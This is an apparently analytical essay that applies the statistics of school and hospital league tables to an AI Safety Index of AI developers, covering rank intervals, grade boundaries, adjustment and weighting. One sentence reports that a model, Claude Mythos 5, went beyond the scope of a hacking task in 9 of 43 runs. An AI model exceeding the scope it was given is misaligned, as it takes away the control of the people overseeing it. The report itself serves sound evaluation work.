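Most of the fine ordering in a league table disappears once someone calculates the error. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, examined results from A-levels, the exams English students take at 18, for 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges. They adjusted for students' results at 16, then drew intervals around the scores of 75 randomly chosen institutions, setting the widths so that two institutions differed significantly only if their intervals did not overlap. The intervals overlapped for about two-thirds of all possible pairs.

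They also looked at unadjusted results from a single local authority, where schools entered 44 students a year on average. Using two years of data, they could distinguish one school from the top six and another from the top four, but could not distinguish any of the rest. They could not distinguish any pair of schools by how much their results had changed between 1993 and 1994. A local newspaper could still have named a most improved school, but without good evidence that it had improved more than the others.

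Surgeons were no easier to rank. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined 17 of the 87 heart surgeons named in New York's 1993 report. Death rates, adjusted for how sick the patients were, ran from 1.0% to 5.5%. The surgeon with the highest rate had lost 13 of 222 patients, and the 95% interval around the rate ran from 2.9% to 9.3%, which just included the state average of 2.99%. Only five of the 17 could be placed confidently in the upper or lower half of the group. Critics had noticed that 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in one year, and they blamed the way the rates were adjusted for illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable when a state ranks people who perform about equally well.

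A *rank interval* expresses this uncertainty as the range of places an institution could plausibly hold. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, explain how to find one by simulation. In an example with three clinics, A has a success rate of 4% (with a 95% interval of 3% to 5%), B 5% (3% to 7%) and C 6% (3% to 10%). Each clinic gets a bell curve centred on its observed rate, with a width that matches its interval. A computer draws one possible rate for each clinic from its curve, ranks the three and records the ranks, then repeats this until it has done 10,000 rounds. C came first in 70% of them, B in 21% and A in 9%, so the clinic with the lowest observed rate still had almost a one in ten chance of being the best. With more clinics, the rank interval runs from the 250th to the 9,750th of a clinic's 10,000 simulated ranks, sorted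 from lowest to highest.

They applied the method to all 52 British clinics that offered in vitro fertilisation in 1994–95, which had carried out 25,730 treatments. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the clinics' live birth rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7% of treatments, and 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average. But only one clinic could be placed confidently in the bottom quarter of the table, and only five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall, 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th. Southmead General was sixth from the top, but with only 82 treatments it could not be placed confidently even in the top half. Sheffield's clinic had dropped 22 places from the year before because its success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

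The table was still useful for identifying a few very good and very bad clinics, though it gave little information about the order of the others. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.65, so clinics that did well one year tended to do well the next.

When a government rewards or punishes the highest and lowest scorers, it is also more likely to pick small institutions. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, studied North Carolina, which gave special recognition each year to the 25 schools whose pupils had improved most. The smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth. Small schools were also more likely to receive the assistance teams that the state sent to its worst performers. Small schools' average scores varied more because a few exceptional or disruptive children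 make a larger difference when there are fewer pupils.

Kane and Staiger also estimated how much of a change in scores lasts. Suppose a school's true score never changes and its errors in three successive years are e₁, e₂ and e₃. The first change in its score is e₂ − e₁ and the second is e₃ − e₂. A lucky second year raises the first change and lowers the second, and the correlation between them is −0.5. If all changes were permanent, and one year's change did not predict the next, the correlation would be 0. For North Carolina's fourth-grade mathematics scores it was −0.37, which is 74% of the way to −0.5, so about three-quarters of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

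Temporary changes can also hide real progress. Hill and DePascale (2003), in *Reliability of No Child Left Behind Accountability Designs*, considered a school that tests 50 pupils a year and truly raises the share who are proficient from 40% to 46%, as much as the federal law required. There would still be a 31% chance that its published figure would not rise, or a 12% chance if it tested 200 pupils.

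### Predicting the next cohort

Parents have a harder problem than the state, because they need to know how a school will perform years from now. A family choosing a secondary school in 2008 had results for pupils who sat their exams in 2007, but their own child would sit them in 2014. Leckie and Goldstein found that the correlation between schools' true scores fell from 0.89 for cohorts one year apart to 0.64 for cohorts five years apart. Of the 35,245 possible pairs of schools, 62.7% differed significantly in the results of pupils who had just taken their exams, but only 2.1% did in the predicted results for 2014. Even 2.1% is probably too high, since they had to use the five-year correlation for a seven-year gap.

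Larger schools would not have helped much, because most of the new uncertainty comes from how the schools will change. Leckie and Goldstein (2011) extended the method in *A note on 'The limitations of school league tables'* and reported that more years of data do not help much either. In their earlier paper, they had concluded that publishing the tables to guide parents was "a somewhat meaningless exercise".

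That conclusion is too strong. Parents have to choose a school, and they do not need 95% confidence to prefer one to another. If scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation of 0.64 and the reliability of 0.96 imply that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen schools will also be the better one five years later about 72% of the time. A parent could reasonably give these odds some weight, although a short bus journey or a good impression on a visit might well outweigh them.

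Customers and regulators who use AI ratings are in the same position as the parents. The panel graded evidence from before June 3, 2026, but anyone choosing a developer now cares how it will handle models the panel never saw.

### Error when the judges are people

Some evidence about AI has sampling error, as a hospital's death rate does. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking task in 9 of 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. A tester can narrow the interval by running the test more times.

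The overall scores in the AI Safety Index come from people's judgements, so their error has other sources. One could argue that the scores have no sampling error, because the panel graded all nine developers in the table and nobody drew those nine at random from a larger group. Some writers on school ratings made a similar argument, that there was no sampling error to allow for because every pupil in the school took the test.

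Hill and DePascale replied that a school's rating is a claim about the school, whose pupils change every year. If the school were just this year's pupils, it would be a new school next year, and no school could ever fail two years in a row. They also argued that it is inconsistent to allow for the chance that a pupil would have scored differently with other questions or on another day, but not for the chance that the school would have had other pupils. Finally, they pointed out that scores varied more from year to year than these two kinds of error together predicted, so ignoring one of them would make the estimate worse.

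The first reply also applies to AI, with a small change. OpenAI's 2.28 is exact for a reader who only wants to know what these seven reviewers thought. But most readers want to know about OpenAI, and seven other equally qualified experts would have produced a different number. The true score here is the average that all such experts would give on the same evidence, which is still an opinion about safety.

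A reviewer who is stricter than others with every developer hardly affects the ranking, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores both fall. Disagreements about a particular developer can change the order, and the Future of Life Institute describes some of these. In the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. In Risk Assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for testing the broadest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research unaided. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

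Adding reviewers reduces this kind of error, just as adding pupils does for schools. Hill and DePascale calculated that a school's average is more reliable with 50 pupils and a mediocre test than with 25 pupils and an excellent one. But the reviewers all read the same grading sheets, so if the institute's staff missed a document, or a developer did little but described it well, all seven grades may be wrong in the same direction.

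In a second paper on school scores, Kane and Staiger (2002) separated the luck of a small sample from one-time events that affect a whole school, such as a severe flu season or a dog barking outside on test day. A larger year group averages out the luck but not the events. Gaps in the grading sheets are like these events, and they probably matter most for the four developers that did not answer the institute's survey.

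### An illustrative margin for the AI Safety Index

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual error. They can see what a plausible amount would do. Suppose that, after removing each reviewer's general strictness, the seven overall scores that reviewers would give a developer have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. That is about one and a half steps on the letter scale, such as the difference between a C and something between a C+ and a B-. If the disagreements about one developer are unrelated to those about another, the 95% margin on the difference between two developers is

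1.96 × 0.5 × √(2/7) ≈ 0.52

Only one of the eight gaps between neighbours in the July table is larger than 0.52, the 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than 0.52. But 24 of the 36 possible pairs differ by more than that, so the scores still separate many developers that aren't neighbours in the table.

To show such a margin on a chart, a rater would need shorter error bars than usual. Goldstein (2014), in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation*, notes that if readers will compare two institutions by checking whether their bars overlap, the bars should be about 0.7 times as long as ordinary 95% intervals. In this example, they would extend 0.26 points on either side of each score instead of 0.37.

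The 0.52 margin is right for someone who chose one pair before seeing the results, but it is too small for someone who searches all 36 pairs for differences. Even if all nine developers truly deserved the same score, there would be a 57% chance that at least one pair differed by more than 0.52. To keep the chance of any such mistake at 5%, the margin must be about 0.83, and none of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking exceeds that.

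A recent method from Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm turns such comparisons into rank intervals with a known error rate. *csranks* (2024) implements it as free software. The method first finds margins of error that hold for all the differences at once, then counts how many institutions are clearly better than a given one and how many are clearly worse. If two developers are clearly better than Meta and two are clearly worse, Meta's place must be between third and seventh. The table applies this counting rule with the illustrative margin of 0.83.

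| Developer | Score | Lead over next | Published place | Illustrative rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.38 | 1 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.27 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.69 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.44 | 4 | 3–7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.01 | 5 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.22 | 6 | 4–9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.18 | 7 | 4–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.14 | 8 | 5–9 |
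| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 9 | 5–9 |

The intervals for the bottom five developers are so wide that any of the five could easily be last, though the institute lists Mistral's last place among its main findings. Even these intervals are approximate, because Mogstad and colleagues' general method relies on large samples and there were only seven reviewers. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) provides exact guarantees for small samples, but only for counts, such as how many people support each political party.

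These results depend on the assumption that the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. If it were below 0.36, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would exceed the margin for a single pair. If it were above 0.66, even Google DeepMind's lead over Meta would not exceed that margin. The example also simplifies how the panel worked. Not every reviewer graded every domain, which makes the error larger. Averaging six domains makes it smaller if a reviewer who is too harsh in one is not also too harsh in the others.

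If errors in the shared grading sheets shifted each developer's score by a further 0.2 points or so (again as a standard deviation), the margin for a single pair would grow from 0.52 to 0.76, more than any gap between neighbours. Adding reviewers, however many, could not bring it below 0.55.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores do not differ significantly, but this does not show that the two are equally good. Given only the original margin of 0.52, there is about a 92% chance that a very large panel would also put Anthropic ahead. For Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the chance that such a panel would keep their order is 51%.

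High reliability also does not make a ranking precise. On the same assumptions, the nine scores have a reliability of about 0.95, nearly as high as for the English schools, mostly because of the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the bottom six alone, reliability is about 0.71, and shrinking Meta's score towards that group's average would lower it from 1.32 to 1.16.

The narrower ratings have even smaller gaps at the top. SaferAI put Anthropic's framework one percentage point above OpenAI's. In the study of White House commitments, a single indicator separated first place from second, so one different yes-or-no judgement could have produced a tie.

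### Changes between editions

The index now has several editions, and comparing them tests the scores without any assumption about the reviewers. Eight developers appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 tables, and their scores in the two have a correlation of 0.96. Much of that correlation again comes from the gap below the top three. Among the other five developers, it is only 0.14. Five are too few to estimate a correlation well, and some of them really did change between editions. Still, a reader could have learned almost nothing about the July order of those five from their December order.

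The December scores show why, since the five developers in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, between 0.98 and 1.17. xAI, in fourth, was only 0.07 ahead of Meta, in sixth, so the two could easily have swapped places without any real change. The 0.52 drop in xAI's score by July is much better evidence of a change than the three places it lost, and the reviewers gave specific reasons for the drop. Some of the movement may still reverse in the next edition, because the developers that moved furthest are the most likely to have had errors in the direction they moved.

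By contrast, the top three developers' scores changed by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points. If all the reviewers' disagreements were random and independent each time, an error of the size in the example would have produced larger changes. But six of the seven July reviewers were also among the eight on the Future of Life Institute's December panel, and they presumably brought the same general opinions of each company both times. The small changes show that these reviewers were consistent, but they can't show whether other experts would agree with them.

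General strictness also matters more here, because it only cancels out when the same panel grades every developer. The average score of the eight developers fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The developers may have become less careful, or the panel may have become stricter, perhaps because two members had left and one had joined. It is impossible to tell which from the overall scores. OpenAI's grade went down, but its score fell by less than the average did, so it moved up relative to the other developers.

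### Letter boundaries

That downgrade came from a drop of only 0.03 points, which took OpenAI's score just below the 2.3 boundary. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, the score would rest on 42 grades, and raising one of them by a step would add 0.3/42 ≈ 0.007. Raising three grades by a step would therefore have kept OpenAI at a C+. In the illustrative example, a new panel of seven with the same general strictness would have a 47% chance of giving it a C+ or better.

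The same letter grade can also cover larger differences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although their scores are 0.27 apart, nine times the change that lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C.

Five of the nine July scores, including OpenAI's, are within 0.05 of a grade boundary. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-, OpenAI 0.02 short of a C+ and xAI 0.05 short of a D-, while Meta is 0.02 above the bottom of a D+ and Google DeepMind 0.01 above the bottom of a C. These distances are all far smaller than any plausible error.

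The scale is also uneven at the bottom. Most neighbouring grades differ by 0.3 or 0.4 points, but a D- is worth 0.7 points more than an F. A reviewer's choice between those two grades therefore moves the score about twice as much as a choice between a C and a C+. This probably makes the scores least reliable in the lower half of the table, where the gaps between developers are smallest and Fs are most common.

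The way the institute converts scores into letters also affects news coverage. It rounds down, so a 2.66 is a C+ although it is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). With the same reviewer grades, rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D. DeepSeek and xAI would have passed with a D-, leaving Mistral as the only developer with an F. eWeek's headline that no major lab topped a C+ would then have been false.

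## Whether the developers are compared on equal terms

A larger panel would make the AI Safety Index more reliable, but the comparison could still be unfair. Anthropic and Mistral differ in how powerful their models are, how many people they employ and which laws apply to them. Hospital raters have a similar problem, because some hospitals operate on much sicker patients than others. The raters usually use *case-mix adjustment*, which corrects results for differences between hospitals' patients.

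### Observed and expected deaths

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes one well-developed method. Hospitals send the department about 40 facts on each heart-surgery patient, such as age and whether the patient has kidney failure. Statisticians compare these facts with deaths across the state to estimate each patient's chance of dying under average care. They then add up the chances for each hospital's patients to get the number of deaths to expect there.

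Suppose a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 1% chance of dying and 20 patients with a 6% chance. It should expect 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 deaths, a rate of 2%. If three patients die, the hospital has lost half as many again as expected. The department multiplies this ratio by the statewide death rate, which was 1.56% for bypass surgery in 2015:

adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate = (3% ÷ 2%) × 1.56% = 2.34%

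In 2015, the adjustment reversed the order of two real hospitals.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Observed rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% |

Maimonides had the highest expected death rate of the state's 38 hospitals, so its patients were probably the sickest. Neither hospital's adjusted rate differed significantly from the state average, and the figures do not prove that Maimonides gave better care. But the observed rates alone would have been a bad reason to prefer Buffalo.

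Adjustment only works for differences that hospitals record honestly. Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, are at extreme risk, and the data do not always reflect the full extent of it. Surgery may still be their best chance. The department therefore left all 610 of these cases out of its 2013–2015 figures, so that surgeons could accept such patients without worrying about their published results.

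Goldstein and Spiegelhalter studied 325 schools and colleges and found a correlation of 0.59 between an institution's raw A-level average and its adjusted score for students in the middle half of the range at 16. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a raw league table would put about 30% of pairs of institutions in the opposite order from an adjusted one.

A rough adjustment may also leave some of the unfairness in place. England's government has published school results separately for pupils who were low, middle and high attainers at 11. Low attainers made up 14% of pupils at one London school and 27% at another. Goldstein criticised the tables in the University of Bristol's *Educational league tables and spurious comparisons*, pointing out that the low attainers at the second school had probably started further behind. If scores at both schools follow bell curves of the same width,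 the low attainers averaged about 0.5 standard deviations below the cut-off at the first school and 0.6 at the second. A rater that compared "frontier" developers only with each other would have the same problem, because those developers' models also differ in capability.

### Choosing an institution and judging one

What a rater should adjust for depends on who will use the ranking. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, start with a parent, who wants to know how much better their child would do at one school than at another. The parent does not care whether the advantage comes from good teaching or from able classmates, because the child would benefit from both. An education authority that wants to reward good staff should count only what the staff contribute:

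effect that matters to a parent = practice + context

effect that matters to an authority = practice

A school's practice includes its leadership, teaching and use of resources, while its context includes the other pupils and the neighbourhood. Both calculations allow for the child's own background. A school with excellent teachers in a very poor area might therefore deserve a reward from the authority but still be the wrong choice for a parent.

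The authority's question is much harder to answer. Researchers rarely have good measures of practice, so they subtract the estimated effect of context and treat the remainder as the effect of practice. But if schools in rich areas also attract better teachers, this method attributes some of the teachers' effect to the area. Raudenbush and Willms suggest treating the result as a bound when the direction of the bias is clear. In this example, the adjusted scores are a lower bound on the quality of practice for schools in rich areas and an upper bound for schools in poor areas.

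A hospital choosing an AI model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how each model would behave with those notes, regardless of whether a safe result comes from the developer's care or from the model being too weak to cause trouble. A regulator deciding whether to punish a developer has to separate the developer's conduct from its circumstances. The AI Safety Index gives the hospital and the regulator the same grade for each developer.

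An adjusted AI ranking would probably have the same bias as the school scores. The three highest-ranked developers also build some of the most capable models and have a lot of money, so subtracting the effect of money or capability would also remove some of the credit for good practice. There are also far too few developers for New York's method. In 2015, the health department had 8,356 bypass operations to estimate the effects of patients' characteristics from. A rater adjusting nine developers' scores for six characteristics would have to estimate seven numbers from nine scores.

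### What a developer starts with

Six characteristics of developers could plausibly play the role that illness plays for hospitals.

| Characteristic | Why it matters | Treatment in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of models | More capable models can do more harm | Affects which developers the institute grades, but not the standard |
| Number of users | A fault can affect more people | No indicator |
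| Open or closed weights | Anyone can alter an open model, but outsiders can also study it freely | One indicator on protecting safeguards from later training |
| Size of company | Small companies have fewer people to run tests | Same standard for every size |
| National law | Governments require different practices | Briefings on Chinese, EU and American state rules |
| Amount published | Reviewers cannot assess what they cannot see | A survey to fill gaps, plus indicators that reward openness |

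A hospital has little control over how sick the people in its area are, whereas an AI developer decides how powerful to make its models and whether to release their weights. Even in schools, Raudenbush and Willms admit, the line between context and practice is blurry, since a school's homework policy may affect how hard parents push their children. For AI developers, much of what looks like context results from their own decisions, though national law is the clearest exception.

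The Future of Life Institute has tried hardest to account for differences in national law. Its staff warned reviewers that a fair comparison between Chinese and American developers is "challenging". American developers often make voluntary commitments, while in China draft laws and standards that are not yet in force play a similar role. The staff thought it unclear which a developer is more likely to follow. Chinese law already requires security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. But the staff found no binding national rules that explicitly address the most severe risks from advanced models, which are the focus of the Risk Assessment domain.

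The institute lets reviewers decide what to do with this information. It says Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. Giving credit for this is reasonable if the reader is a customer, because a legally required security test can protect people as well as a voluntary one, but it is too generous if the reader is judging Z.ai's managers. Other parts of the index may be too harsh on Chinese developers, because two of the ten Information Sharing indicators reward participation in G7 and EU schemes, and China belongs to neither.

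National differences probably explain only a modest part of the ranking. The five American-owned developers score an average of 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of 1.04. The difference between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01.

The institute does much less to account for differences in capability, since it holds all the developers it selects to the same standards. The grades also do not always cover a developer's most powerful model. For Anthropic, the Risk Assessment sheet covered Claude Opus 4.7, although the company also had Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that was considerably better at hacking.

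### A better grade and a greater risk

Suppose developer X has weak models and poor practices, while developer Y has powerful models and good practices. Suppose also that an average developer's safeguards would prevent half the harm its models could do. The units of harm in this table are arbitrary.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without safeguards | 1 | 10 |
| Share that its safeguards prevent | 20% | 80% |
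| Remaining harm | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected harm with average safeguards | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Remaining harm ÷ expected harm | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Y deserves the better grade for its practices. By New York's method, X does 60% more harm than an average developer would with the same models, and Y does 60% less. But Y does two and a half times as much harm as X. It would have to prevent 92% of the harm its models could do to match X's total.

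Y therefore has better practices for its level of danger but is not less dangerous. A high grade in the AI Safety Index is evidence about a developer's practices, and readers who infer that the developer poses less total risk are also assuming something about its models. That assumption could easily be wrong for the top three, whose models are among the most powerful. METR's reviewers, for example, attributed Anthropic's low risk in the summer of 2026 mainly to the limits of its models.

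Judging Y only by the last row of the table would also be too lenient, because Y's models exist only because Y built them, whereas a hospital's patients would be ill wherever they were treated. Y could reply that a less careful company would soon have built equally powerful models. If that is true, Y's good practices may reduce the total harm, and the ratio is a fair way to judge it. If competition from Y instead makes other developers move faster, Y is responsible for some harm that does not appear in its own column.

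X's advantage may not last. If its models become as powerful as Y's are now and its safeguards still prevent only 20% of the harm, it will do 8 units of harm, four times as much as Y does today. It would do even more if its safeguards worked less well on stronger models. A low grade for a developer with weak models is therefore useful as a warning about its future models, even if it poses little risk today.

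### Developers that did not answer

Developers also differ in how much they publish, which is a problem because it affects what reviewers know about everything else. The five developers that answered the institute's survey hold the top five places in the ranking, with an average score of 1.83, while the four that did not answer average 0.58.

Careful developers are probably more willing to answer, and answering probably also raises a developer's grade, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. xAI's score fell by 0.52 in the first edition for which it didn't answer. But reviewers also had serious complaints about its conduct, so its silence did not necessarily cause the fall.

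A rater can treat missing survey answers in several ways. Suppose a domain has four equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 4. A developer scores 2 on each of two indicators from public evidence, and only the survey could provide evidence on the other two.

- **Scoring silence as zero:** (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.0, a D
- **Leaving it blank:** (2 + 2)/2 = 2.0, a C
- **Reporting a range:** from (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.0 to (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.0, or anything from a D to a B

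Scoring unanswered questions as zero gives developers a reason to answer, but it treats good practices that a developer keeps private as if they did not exist. Leaving those questions out of the score assumes that the hidden practices are as good as the visible ones, and it would let a developer raise its score by answering only the questions that suited it. Giving a range of possible scores avoids both assumptions. The range may be too wide to rank the developer, but it fairly reflects what the rater knows.

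How to score missing information depends on the indicator. If the indicator is whether a developer has published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers cannot find one, the correct score is zero. If it is whether staff can safely report a danger, silence does not settle the question. Silence can still be some evidence of poor practice, especially when a developer has little reason not to answer. A developer could easily describe its whistleblowing policy, but it has good reasons not to describe its defences against model theft. Chinese developers may also be wary of a survey from a foreign nonprofit, although Z.ai answered it.

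The institute does not prescribe any of these methods, so reviewers have to decide how to score missing answers. It also scores whether developers answered the survey, so a developer that did not can lose points both for the missing information and for not answering. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, getting an F instead of an A on the survey indicator would directly lower the overall score by only 4/60 ≈ 0.07. That is still about seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

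### Whether adjustment excuses poor performance

Some people object to adjustment because they think it makes excuses for bad institutions. England had this argument about *contextual value added*, a measure of pupils' progress that took account of their backgrounds as well as their earlier results. The Department for Education rejected the measure in its 2010 white paper, *The Importance of Teaching*. FFT Education Datalab's *Should we bring back contextual value added?* (2019) quotes the department's view that it was morally wrong to use a measure that "entrenches low aspirations for children because of their background". The department argued that pupils poor enough to get free school meals should make as much progress as others with the same starting point, especially since their schools would receive extra money.

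The government's later measure, Progress 8, therefore adjusts for pupils' results at 11 but not for their backgrounds. *Should we adjust for pupil background in school value-added models?* (Leckie and Goldstein, 2018) examined its effects on 3,098 schools. Pupils who had recently been eligible for free school meals made 0.43 of a grade less progress per subject than other pupils, so a school that taught many eligible pupils could look bad even if its teaching was average. Adjusting for poverty and six other characteristics reduced the standard deviation of schools' scores from 0.40 to 0.35 of a grade and greatly changed many schools' apparent performance.

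Leckie and Goldstein also thought the government was inconsistent, because if adjusting for poverty lowers expectations of poor pupils, adjusting for results at 11 must lower expectations of pupils who did badly at that age. This is a good reply to the moral argument, but the worry about excuses remains. If poor pupils tend to go to worse schools, some of their slower progress is the schools' fault, and adjusting for poverty would hide that. The department still saw a use for comparing similar schools. In the same white paper, it promised to publish groups of them so that schools could find others to learn from, alongside a minimum standard for every school.

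A common minimum is even easier to defend for AI developers, because a small developer can delay a powerful model until it can afford to test it properly, whereas children cannot choose whether to be poor. If somebody used the model to build a biological weapon, the harm would be the same whatever the size of the company. The institute is therefore right not to lower its standards for small companies.

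Adjusting for capability would usually have the opposite effect, because raters would expect more from developers with the most powerful models. If Anthropic's model is closer than Mistral's to being able to help someone build a weapon, the lack of a human uplift trial is a more serious failure at Anthropic, even though Anthropic got a C+ for Risk Assessment and Mistral an F.

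## How much the order depends on the rater's choices

Whether to expect more from developers with powerful models is one of several decisions a rater has to make. A rater also decides what the ranking covers, which indicators to score, how much each one counts and who does the scoring. The result is usually a weighted average:

composite score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are a developer's scores on n indicators or domains, and the w's are their weights, which add up to 1. Leaving an indicator out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Adding reviewers reduces reviewer error but not the effect of these decisions, because reviewers working from the same list of indicators all miss whatever is not on it.

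### Hospital rankings under other weights

Suppose three hospitals get these scores out of 100.

| Hospital | Waiting times | Infection control | Composite, equal weights | Composite, infection control at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 77.5 | 76 |

A and B swap places when the weights change, because each is better than the other at something. C is better than both of them at everything, so it comes first with any weights.

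Many real hospitals have mixed records like those of A and B. In *How Robust Are Hospital Ranks Based on Composite Performance Measures?* (2005), Rowena Jacobs, Maria Goddard and Peter Smith built composite scores for English hospitals, then varied the weights and the rules for combining the indicators. Some hospitals moved almost half the length of the table, although their performance had not changed.

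Raters differ in more than their weights. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Matt Austin and colleagues, 2015) compared four American hospital ratings, from U.S. News & World Report, HealthGrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. Of the 844 hospitals that were high performers in at least one rating, only 10% were high performers in another, and none were in all four.

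Some of this disagreement is reasonable. U.S. News looked for hospitals that treat the most difficult cases well, while Leapfrog looked for those that avoid errors, injuries and infections. A patient with a rare cancer and a patient who needs a routine knee operation could sensibly consult different lists. The trouble is that all four raters seemed to be answering the same question of which hospitals are best.

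### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

Changing the domain weights could not reverse the order at the top of the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads there. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, so the lead must be smaller than 0.4. Risk Assessment now counts for a sixth of the overall score. For OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, it would have to count for more than half, assuming the other five domains kept equal weights. Google DeepMind would also need a single domain to count for more than half to overtake OpenAI. Few readers would choose such uneven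 weights, so the order of the top four probably depends little on how the rater weights the domains.

The order lower down is less secure. xAI is seventh largely because it got an F in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C-. Without that domain, the three are about level.

The calculation has to allow for rounding, which can hide up to 0.4 points behind most letters and 0.7 behind an F. Averaging all six letters would add up six rounding errors, and would give Z.ai 0.57 instead of its published 0.88. It is more accurate to start from the published overall score and remove only the domain in question:

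score without Current Harms = (6 × overall score − Current Harms score) ÷ 5

For xAI, this gives (3.9 − 0)/5 = 0.78 if its F was a zero, and 0.64 if it was just below a D-. The ranges below also allow for rounding in the overall scores.

| Developer | Published score | Score without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.64–0.71 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.63–0.79 |
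| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.25–0.40 |

xAI could therefore be fifth, sixth or seventh. Leaving out any one of the other five domains would keep it behind both Chinese companies.

A reader can weight Current Harms differently without thinking it unimportant. Someone who worries only about catastrophes might count just Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. xAI got a D-, a D and an F in those, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got an F, a D- and an F, so xAI would probably be fifth. A business choosing a customer-service chatbot might look only at Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ahead of Meta, and xAI and Mistral are at the bottom.

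Equally weighted domains also do not influence the order equally. In Existential Safety, six of the nine developers failed and none scored above a D+, while Information Sharing grades ranged from D- to B+. Going by the letter grades, Information Sharing contributes about 0.43 points to Anthropic's overall lead over Mistral, and Existential Safety about 0.22. If every developer failed Existential Safety completely, the domain would have no influence on the order, however important the institute considered it.

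Scores within the domains are weighted too. For its indicator on the quality of whistleblowing policies, the institute's staff gave each of 29 items a score out of 10, sorted the items into five groups and averaged the groups. Eight items cover reporting channels and four cover AI-specific protections, so each AI-specific item counts twice as much as each item on channels. Anthropic's policy scored 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. If all 29 items had counted equally, the difference would have been 0.03 points instead of 0.3.

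At least those weights are public, unlike the ones the panel's reviewers chose for themselves within each domain. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grading consistent. The experts' weights may well be better than those in a fixed formula, but readers cannot check how different weights would change the results.

SaferAI publishes its weights, and changing them can change which company ranks first. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI above Anthropic at identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%). Anthropic did slightly better at treating risks (41% to 38%) and much better at governance (49% to 35%). Governance counts for a quarter of the total. If it counted for less than about 19%, with the rest divided equally among the other three categories, OpenAI would come first.

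### Why raters disagree about Meta

If domain weights were the only thing that differed between raters, nobody should rank Meta above Google DeepMind. SaferAI does, though only just.

| Rater | What it covers | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of safety frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Developers' actions to prevent catastrophe | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Six domains of safety practice | 1.32 (D+) | 2.01 (C) |

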